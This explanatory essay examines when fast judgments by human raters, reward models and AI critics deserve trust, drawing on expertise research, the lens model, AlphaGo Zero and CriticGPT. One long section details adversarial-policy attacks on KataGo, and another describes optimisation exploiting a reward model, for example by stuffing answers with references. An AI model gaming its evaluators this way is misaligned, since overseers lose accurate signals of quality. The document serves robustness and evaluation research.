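# When to trust the fast judgments of AI systems and their human raters

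## What makes a fast judgment trustworthy

Developers train and check AI systems largely by using quick verdicts on their output. For example, a person picks the better of two replies to a question, or a model marks a line of a computer program as faulty or scores an essay. These are fast judgments, made in one pass or within a few minutes, without working the question through or testing the answer. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1950s in nurses, firefighters, stockbrokers and many others, and they now largely agree on when a person's fast judgment deserves trust. They developed that account for people, so applying it to AI systems takes some care.

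### Raters, reward models and critics

A rater is a person who scores or compares AI outputs, usually for pay. Raters' choices seldom act on a language model directly. Developers first collect many thousands of comparisons, in each of which a rater saw two answers to one prompt and chose between them. They then fit a separate model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

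P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and a two-point lead for A raises it to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether A is true or whether it helped anyone.

Once the reward model exists, it can score the language model's answers in place of the raters. A training algorithm then repeatedly shifts the language model towards answers that score well. If the raters were biased towards long answers and the reward model learned that bias, the language model learns it too, along with the raters' good judgment.

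A critic is a model that developers train or prompt to find errors in a piece of work. It usually describes the errors in words, such as "this loop never ends" or "this reference does not exist." A rater may read these remarks before choosing, or developers may use them directly in training. Reward models and critics are both learned judges, meaning trained models that evaluate outputs.

Developers rely on fast judgments even where they would prefer something better, because checking everything slowly is impractical. If a training run needs a million scores and a careful person takes five minutes for each, the scoring would take about 83,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work. A reward model needs a fraction of a second per answer. For many questions, the truth also becomes clear late or never. Whether advice about a quarrel with a landlord was any good may become clear only months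 later, and then only to the person who asked.

### Two psychologists who expected to disagree

Later writers mostly start from the account in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Gary Klein had spent his career on how experts succeed. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to list and weigh their options. The commanders usually came up with only one plan, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed likely to work. If the plan had a flaw they altered it, and if they could not easily alter it they turned to the next most plausible one.

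As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could foretell how they would do in combat, but statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. He still had this feeling after seeing the statistics, and he named it the illusion of validity. A 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl had helped him make sense of the experience. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas predicted better in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

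The two authors found that they mostly agreed, and that their views had seemed to conflict because they had studied different kinds of task. Both accept the definition of intuition given by Herbert Simon, who studied chess players: it is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer.

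Their best illustration comes from a neonatal intensive care unit, where nurses could identify infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. Researchers took them through particular incidents step by step and identified a set of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme for newcomers. So the nurses had learned to recognise real signs of infection without being able to list them.

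### Valid cues, and a chance to learn them

If intuition is recognition, the situation must contain something to recognise. Kahneman and Klein call an environment high in validity when there are stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events. A building about to collapse in a fire very probably gives early signs, but a share price about to rise very probably gives no public ones, since traders would already have acted on them and moved the price. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same class as share prices, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at them than newspaper readers. Outcomes can still be uncertain in a high-validity environment. Poker counts as one because a skilled player reliably finds the better bets, even though they still lose many hands.

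The judge must also have learned the cues, which takes prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice depends on the skill. One estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, but a small child learns to tell dogs from cats with far fewer examples than that figure would suggest.

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) makes clear that a task can meet one of these requirements without the other. Someone who guesses coin flips gets perfect feedback within a second but has nothing to learn from it. An emergency room doctor sees symptoms that do indicate the disease, but sees only the immediate result and rarely the later ones, which also depend on what other doctors and the patient did. A weather forecaster has informative cues and learns the next day whether it rained, every working day for years.

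Meeting both conditions does not guarantee skill. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which young players would do well but gave too much weight to how a player looked.

The evidence in favour of fast judgment also has a weakness. Meehl's clinicians were judged against recorded outcomes, but researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by their colleagues' opinions and a history of successes, because nobody can rerun a fire with a different commander. *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground* (2015) uses Kahneman and Klein's own reasoning to question whether a human is the best decision-maker at a fire. That seems a fair challenge to the claim that commanders decide as well as anyone or anything could. It does much less to weaken the claim that experienced commanders read fires better than novices do, which is the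 only claim the argument about learning depends on.

### Shanteau's professions, and skill that comes in pieces

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already suggested why two groups of researchers held such different opinions of experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people who judge stable things, such as physicists. According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found that experienced people performed poorly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

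Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for having skill at some tasks in a profession but little or none at others that look similar, and they think it is the norm. An auditor may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature well but hail less well. The tasks can be closely related, as in Larrick and Feiler's example of a financial analyst who can value a company's shares sensibly but cannot reliably predict which way the price will move next.

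Hiring professionals may not be enough to fix AI evaluation. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses Kahneman and Klein to argue that crowdsourced raters and stronger models cannot replace experts. It lists healthcare diagnosis, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment among the fields where expert intuition may qualify, but intelligence analysts and court judges are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. The paper claims only that important tasks in these fields may meet the conditions for trustworthy intuition. This fits with fractionated expertise, in which professionals are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. A job title is therefore weak evidence that an analyst's judgment can be trusted. One would also have to know which task the analyst performs for the AI developer, and whether the analyst found out how earlier judgments of that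 kind turned out.

### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein think judges mostly cannot feel when they have reached the limits of their skill. Skilled and unskilled intuitions both come to mind unprompted as a single response, and nothing in the experience distinguishes them. Confidence tends to depend on how consistent the available information is, so weak, redundant evidence can leave a judge very sure.

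People relying on unskilled intuition often answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When told that Julie read fluently at four and asked to guess her grade average at graduation, most people choose a grade about as impressive as her early reading. They rate her reading and convert that rating into a grade, although early reading predicts later grades only weakly. Kahneman calls this attribute substitution. A rater with three minutes to decide whether an answer is correct would be doing the same thing if they in effect decided whether it reads well.

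Klein considered weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists a partial exception. They typically refuse to give opinions on matters outside their competence, perhaps because they get clear feedback and directly face the consequences of their mistakes. Even so, the authors recommend judging an intuition from outside, by examining the environment and the judge's history of learning in it.

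### Where algorithms do better than people

Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies that compared clinical judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. They argue that this doesn't show the clinicians were inept, because there was no evidence that the clinicians had missed a strong cue that the formula used in these noisy tasks. The formula did better because it found weak cues and applied them the same way every time. Consistency is also why a statistical model of a judge's own past verdicts is usually more accurate than the judge.

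Algorithms also outperform people at the other extreme, where cues are so good that almost every judgment is right, as with automatic trains at airports. People's remaining errors there come from lapses of attention, which machines don't have. Human skill therefore has its best chance between the extremes, where cues are strong enough to learn but too varied to write down as rules.

Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for building such an algorithm: confidence that one has the right variables, a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the cost, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. They were thinking of formulas for loans and diagnoses. A reward model for chat answers has plenty of similar cases, but it looks weakest on the criterion and the changing conditions.

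### Environments that teach the wrong lesson

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. The physician Lewis Thomas described a doctor in a New York hospital, early in the twentieth century, who was known for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else. The doctor believed that the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, and felt each patient's tongue before making a prediction. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor was carrying typhoid from one patient to the next on unwashed hands. The doctor had plenty of practice and clear feedback, but every confirmed case strengthened a false belief.

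The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the story in 2001 to introduce wicked learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In kind environments, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes to the judgments that produced or predicted them. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the idea more exact by separating the setting where a judge learns (L) from the target setting where the judge uses what was learned (T). An environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked when it differs systematically. The paper's running example is a personnel manager who learns from past recruits how well a test predicts performance, then applies the lesson to new candidates.

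| How L and T relate | What happens to the personnel manager |
|---|---|
| They match (kind) | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| They match apart from random error (kind) | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| L lacks part of T (wicked) | Low scorers never get the job, so the manager never sees how they would have done |
| T is only a part of L (wicked) | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager does not know it |
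| L and T overlap, with systematic distortion (wicked) | High scorers get excellent mentors, which raises their performance and flatters the test |
| L and T share nothing (wicked) | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no bearing on the job |

Wickedness in this sense is different from difficulty. A kind environment can be so noisy that nobody predicts well in it, and Hogarth and colleagues say that a judge may do better in some wicked ones. In a wicked environment, errors lean in one direction instead of being random. Collecting more cases helps with random error but does little for a manager whose cases are all filtered in the same way.

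### The lens model

An older piece of mathematics shows how these factors combine. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, treats a judgment and an outcome as two separate functions of the same cues. Take a nurse who estimates how ill an infant is from temperature, skin colour and movement. A statistician can fit one weighted sum of those cues that best predicts the illness, and another that best reproduces the nurse's estimates. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the relation between them as the lens model equation:

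r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is achievement, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the outcomes.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge gives the cues about the weight they deserve.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the verdicts and the weighted sum that best describes them.
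- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge has picked up something real that the sums miss, such as a cue nobody listed or a combination of cues.

The two square roots measure how much each sum leaves unexplained, which is the part C applies to. When C is zero, achievement is the product of G, Re and Rs, so one low value is enough to keep it low. A very good judge might have G = 0.95 and Rs = 0.9. If Re is 0.9, then r is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77. If Re is 0.3, the same judge reaches only about 0.26. Even perfect weights and perfect consistency would raise that only to 0.30, because weak cues limit achievement however consistent the judge is.

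Finding a better cue can raise r. If C is 0.5 in the weak task, the right-hand term adds about 0.21, bringing r to roughly 0.46. In that case, the list of cues was incomplete, as it was for the infants before anyone interviewed the nurses.

Karelaia and Hogarth gathered 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments; the published *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) reports 249 environments. Average achievement was a respectable 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80, predictability at 0.79 and C at 0.05. Across the whole collection, neither matching nor consistency had any noticeable correlation with predictability. People applied their rules about as steadily in noisy tasks as in predictable ones, which fits the point about confidence, since a judge's steady manner is weak evidence that the task is predictable. Consistency did rise with predictability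 in the subset of field studies, so the overall pattern may partly reflect laboratory conditions.

Two other results are harder to reconcile with Kahneman and Klein. Experts were no more accurate than novices, and once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks, their only advantage was greater consistency. People did improve with practice, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling them the outcomes helped, whereas telling them how the cues relate to the outcome did. One should probably not make too much of this feedback result, because the learning experiments averaged only about 103 trials, compared with years of experience on a hospital ward, and earlier work had found outcome feedback useful in simple tasks with two cues and unhelpful in complicated, uncertain ones. Still, the result suggests that people learn slowly from hearing "right" or "wrong" after each case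 when there are many weak cues, and that a rater might learn more from an explanation of which features go with errors.

### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

Reports on AI judges include three kinds of figures that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often the verdicts turn out to be right. Agreement is how often judges give the same verdict. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

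Suppose two judges each review ten short proofs, five sound and five with a buried error. Both pass all ten, saying they are 90% sure each time. Their agreement is 100%, but their accuracy is only 50%, so their 90% confidence is badly calibrated. A third judge also passes all ten but reports 50% confidence each time. This judge is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting good proofs from bad.

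Larrick and Feiler report that when people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. They also report that when meteorologists in one study gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained on 90% of those occasions. Calibration error, a common summary figure for models, is an average of gaps between confidence and accuracy, like the 20-point gap in the first example.

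Studies often report agreement between raters because it can be measured without knowing the correct ratings. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), a language model rated several qualities of comments made to surgeons. Repeated runs of the model scored between 0.92 and 1.00 against each other, on a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement. The model's ratings were also close to the average of two human raters on most qualities, for example 0.79 on whether a comment was actionable, though the margins were wide because there were only 30 comments. The paper reasonably describes this as good alignment with expert judgment, but agreement doesn't show whether the comments rated as actionable led anyone to act differently.

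### When the judge is a trained model

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people and fairly simple formulas, so applying their conditions to learned judges extends their work. Only measurements of those judges can show how well the conditions carry over.

Some of it looks favourable. A reward model with fixed parameters gives the same answer the same score on Tuesday as on Monday, apart from small computational effects, so it escapes the wavering that costs human judges so much. It can also learn from more comparisons than any rater will see in a lifetime. (Rs in the lens equation is not quite the same as this repeatability. It measures how well a weighted sum of the listed cues describes the verdicts, and a perfectly repeatable network can score low on it by using cues that nobody listed.)

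The quality of the feedback is more doubtful. In training, a reward model is corrected on each comparison according to which answer a rater chose. This feedback is immediate and unambiguous, which seems to match the ideal that Kahneman and Klein describe. The rater's choice may be nearly as good as an outcome if the rater could see which answer was right, but if the rater went by fluency, training makes the model better at predicting a preference for fluency.

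When someone else's verdict replaces the outcome in the lens model, r measures agreement with that verdict. Karelaia and Hogarth left studies of this type out of their analysis, but the comparison can still be useful. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model to test whether language models weight cues in the same direction and to the same degree as particular organisations do. A high score would show that a model fits an organisation's policy, but not whether the policy is wise.

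Optimisation pressure has a weaker parallel in the psychology. Training a language model against a reward model is a long search for answers that score well, and it finds overrated answers as readily as good ones. Suppose that ordinary answers with more references tend to be more accurate, and the reward model has learned this. Training then produces answers stuffed with references, and the number of references stops being a reliable sign of accuracy. The nurse and the fire commander judged cases that had not been selected to look good to them. The closest parallel is the stock market, where a useful sign loses its value once others act on it. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, the reward model learned on one population of answers and now judges another, which its own scores helped to create.

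Another weakness of a one-pass judge is that it recognises a pattern but doesn't mentally test its response. The fire commanders Klein studied did both, imagining how their plan would play out before they gave the order.

When a human judge goes wrong, researchers can only infer from the verdicts which cues the judge used, but they can look inside a trained model. *Represented but misread* (2026) splits a language model's judgment into two lenses in series: the model first encodes the cues of a text in its internal representation, then reads that representation out into an answer. Linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to the model's internal activity, test whether the truth is recoverable from the representation. If it is and the answer is still wrong, the readout is at fault, and giving the model more information would be the wrong repair. The paper finds that post-training, the later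 stage that shapes how a model answers, mainly changes the readout.

### Can language models cope with wicked environments?

In *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), both at the company aampe, argue that the way language models are built leaves them unable to navigate wicked environments, where rules shift, feedback is ambiguous and novelty is constant. They say a language model has a memory like the one behind a practised skill such as piano playing. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone puts it back into the prompt, its parameters stay fixed while it runs, and retraining it on new data damages what it knew before. They recommend that developers pair it with a separate module that learns from results.

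The paper's premise that language models fall short of true semantic reasoning is out of date. Its example is the step from "all mammals breathe air" and "whales are mammals" to "whales breathe air", and current models carry out far longer deductions than that. The point about memory holds better for a model without notes than for one that keeps and consults them, as the paper partly concedes when it discusses systems that store summaries of past conversations.

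The larger problem is that Wheeler and Jeunen rely on changing rules to call an environment "wicked", while Hogarth and colleagues point out that a changing environment can be kind if a judge can learn the pattern of change, as people learn the seasons. Memory also doesn't correct misleading feedback: the typhoid doctor was misled despite remembering previous patients perfectly well. In Wheeler and Jeunen's own example, a customer abruptly leaves a shopping conversation, perhaps because they were annoyed or because the doorbell rang. A human shop assistant could not tell which. The proposed module would record the departure and adjust its estimates, but in the wrong direction if departures are a misleading sign of dissatisfaction.

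The module would help with one kind of wicked learning environment, in which a judge who always picks the favourite never sees how the other options would have turned out. A manager who never hires low scorers, for example, can't learn whether any of them would have done well. The module avoids this problem by deliberately trying options that do not currently look best, though a person or a simple program can experiment in the same way.

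A judge can also draw on knowledge gained outside the setting where it works. Larrick and Feiler stress that people learn collectively. Medical students start from thousands of past studies, and people can learn from others which mushrooms are poisonous. A language model absorbs a lot of this second-hand knowledge in training. It may therefore judge well in a setting with terrible feedback, provided that someone once learned the relevant cues under better conditions and those cues still hold.

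A narrower version of the argument does apply to reward models and critics. A judge with fixed parameters and no record of its past cases does not improve with use. If it overrates a certain kind of answer at first, it will still do so after ten million verdicts, unless its developers find out how some of those verdicts turned out and retrain it.

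## Go programs: instant judgments trained on millions of finished games

A program that learns Go by playing against itself gets the result of every game, and few human professionals get feedback that complete. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones and try to enclose more territory than the opponent. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and the group is removed from the board. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the game as having deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. Both players can also see everything on the board that affects the result, though it may be hard to read.

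### What the network outputs, and what corrects it

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single neural network that takes in a position and its recent history and gives two outputs in one pass. The policy output, p, assigns a probability to every possible move. The value output, v, estimates whether the player to move will win, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Earlier versions of AlphaGo had a separate network for each job, so people still speak of policy networks and value networks.

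During training, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds, instead of simply playing the move its policy rated highest. Each simulation followed a line of promising moves to a new position, got the network's value for that position, and added it to a running average for each move that led there. Moves with good averages got more simulations, and the program chose its move according to how many each one received.

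When a game ended, the program scored it by the rules and stored every position with two labels. One was π, the share of simulations that each move had received. The other was z, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusted the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If v is 0.6, meaning an 80% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.16 after a win and 2.56 after a loss. If the player wins 80% of many similar positions, a v of 0.6 gives the lowest average penalty, so training rewards good calibration. The second term penalises the policy for giving low probability to moves the search favoured, and the third keeps the parameters small.

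At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds. The larger of two training runs produced 29 million games in about 40 days. It made 3.1 million updates with 2,048 positions each, for a total of about 6.3 billion labelled positions, counting repeats. A single position's label, the result of its game, can mislead because a player may blunder away a winning position fifty moves later, but such blunders should mostly average out.

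Only the value output learns directly from the results of games. The policy output learns to imitate the program's own slower search. This works because the search usually finds stronger moves than the policy does alone, and because finished games keep correcting the values the search relies on.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It matched human moves more often than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training, so agreement with experts was a poor measure of strength here. However, the network trained on human games was better at predicting who would win games between human professionals. Even in friendly conditions, then, the self-taught network's judgment was best on the kind of game it had learned from.

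### With search and without it

Silver and colleagues tested the network without search by entering a player in their tournament that always made the move to which the network gave the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The player was 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015, so it would be expected to win a little over a third of the games between them. The same network with five seconds of search per move reached 5,185. The Elo formula converts that gap of 2,130 points to odds of more than 100,000 to one, which would take too many games to check in practice.

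*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) provides a second measurement, from a chess tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Each played some games with 400 simulations per move and others with only one of its two outputs. The Go and chess ratings below are on different scales, so only the gaps within a row are meaningful.

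| Program | Policy output alone | Value output alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not tested | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added roughly 440 to 690 points in chess, much less than in Go. Some of that difference may come from the games, but AlphaGo Zero could also run far more than 400 simulations in its five seconds. Even without search, playing from the value output is slightly slower than a single evaluation, because the program has to score the position after each legal move, and there are typically about thirty.

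Ruoss and colleagues trained their own network on evaluations from Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, rather than on game results. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, and the network learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations. Without search, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there, its rating was only 2,299, compared with 2,713 for Stockfish limited to 50 milliseconds per legal move. A fast network can therefore learn a lot from a strong engine's slower evaluations, but this one remained well behind the engine.

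Search is still useful, even with newer networks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level from its policy output alone, without search. But the leading engines still search, and in April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3,652 and Leela 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

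### An opponent trained to find the mistakes

In self-play, each copy of a program gains by exploiting the other's errors. Idealised versions of this process provably end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how far this holds for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, and its network without search is comparable to a top-100 European player, according to the paper.

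Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random parameters and played against KataGo instead of itself, learning only from its own moves. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. A random player would lose every game to a strong opponent, so training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones as the adversary improved.

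The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the strict scoring rules for computer Go put the adversary ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while doing so could still make it lose, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

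The adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by leading it into one kind of position. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, its value output gives it a better than 99% chance of winning, and this estimate often drops only one move before the ring is captured. KataGo's training penalised overconfidence billions of times, but hardly ever on a position like this.

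The failure also shows a limit to slow checking, because KataGo's search uses the network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network misjudges the ring at every step until the capture, thousands of simulations mostly repeat the same error. The adversary's win rate did fall as KataGo ran more simulations, but it took a lot of computation to avoid a mistake that a novice can learn to avoid in minutes.

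People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

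### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, and later raised that share to a few tenths of a percent. Against a network from May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games when KataGo ran 32 simulations per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

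In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks from that effort and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which spreads information between neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's creator, David Wu, had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of telling whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings.

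| Defended program | New attacker | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
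| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning once the defended program searched more, and defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. But most of the new attacks were variants of the old one, with a longer ring or a smaller group inside it. To a human, the variants look much alike and are about equally easy to handle.

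In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary of this work, Wu explained why the repairs don't carry over. Fights around rings take an enormous number of forms, depending for example on the ring's size and whether the group inside is safe. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them and few rings. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't seem to transfer to rings, so an attacker needs to find only one form that training missed.

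Given the transformer result, the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so both may fail to detect that a ring is in danger. The ring then survives, its owner wins, and the game is correctly labeled a win, but only against an opponent with the same weakness.

The "gift" attack exploits a different kind of error. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones because it overlooks a rule against repeating positions, which almost never affects the result. Wu describes this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring.

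### If the positions almost never come up

The peer-reviewed version, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), still reports that none of the defences withstood attackers who adapted to them. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how KataGo's 2026 networks would fare. KataGo remains formidable in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, but 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Shin started with two extra stones. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move. Even so, observers had thought that a single win for Shin would be a success. Pelrine, by contrast, could give a KataGo bot nine extra stones and win.

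That contrast supports a reasonable reply to the adversarial work, that ring positions almost never arise unless someone is aiming for them. KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it heavily for about three years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness in that time. The ring problem hardly matters to a player who wants to know where last night's game went wrong.

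The reply holds as long as nobody chooses positions for their effect on the judge. If KataGo misjudged one ordinary game in 10,000, its record would look nearly perfect, yet an opponent who could steer towards that kind of game would win most of the time. Those years of heavy use also show that ordinary use is a poor way to find such errors. Training a language model against a reward model is closer to the case with an attacker than to ordinary use.

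KataGo's reputation can help hide the error. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a newspaper report on Shin's second game, notes that when an AI leaves an unsettled group alone, human opponents are almost certain it has a reply ready. They are usually right, but in the ring attack, KataGo leaves the group alone because its network wrongly rates the group as safe.

The attack required favourable conditions. The adversary had unlimited queries to a frozen copy of KataGo, and it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong programs it had not trained against. Restricting queries or updating a judge often would presumably make such weaknesses harder to find. These measures would do less to stop someone who already understood the weakness, since Pelrine beat one of those two programs by hand while the program was running 100,000 simulations per move.

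## Critics of code and proofs, whose verdicts can be checked

A Go program gets the result of every game it plays. Critics of code and proofs can get feedback nearly as good, because people can check whether a program works or a proof holds without asking for anyone's opinion. Developers can run a program against tests, short checks that a given input produces the right output. They can also plant a bug and see whether the critic finds it. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

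All of this feedback has gaps. A test covers only the inputs its author thought of. A planted bug shows whether the critic catches it, but not whether the critic's other complaints are true. A Lean check settles whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether it is the statement people cared about.

### How OpenAI trained a critic on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to review short pieces of ChatGPT's code, mostly in Python. Newer reviewers have replaced it, but its training shows clearly how a critic can learn from known errors:

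1. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. Models wrote three reviews of the altered code.
3. The same contractor ranked these reviews alongside their own description. They also rated whether each one caught the bug, left out anything serious, or contained invented bugs and trivial complaints.
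4. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the contractors' overall rankings and trained the critic against it.

The contractor in step 3 planted a bug and so knows where at least one is, while someone who rates reviews of unaltered code has to find the bugs first. When OpenAI left out the planted bugs, contractors agreed less about which reviews were better, and the resulting critics did much worse in automated evaluations.

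For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers also reviewed code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ChatGPT without the special training still caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who did not know who had written each review preferred the models' reviews to the human ones over 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself.

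McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor performance mainly to writing fewer comments, and then to not knowing particular Python libraries. So CriticGPT beat the reviewers OpenAI had hired, who may not have been the best available. The 63% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, since planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than natural ones, and CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted ones.

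CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. A reviewer who lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. OpenAI made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 candidate reviews and choosing the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

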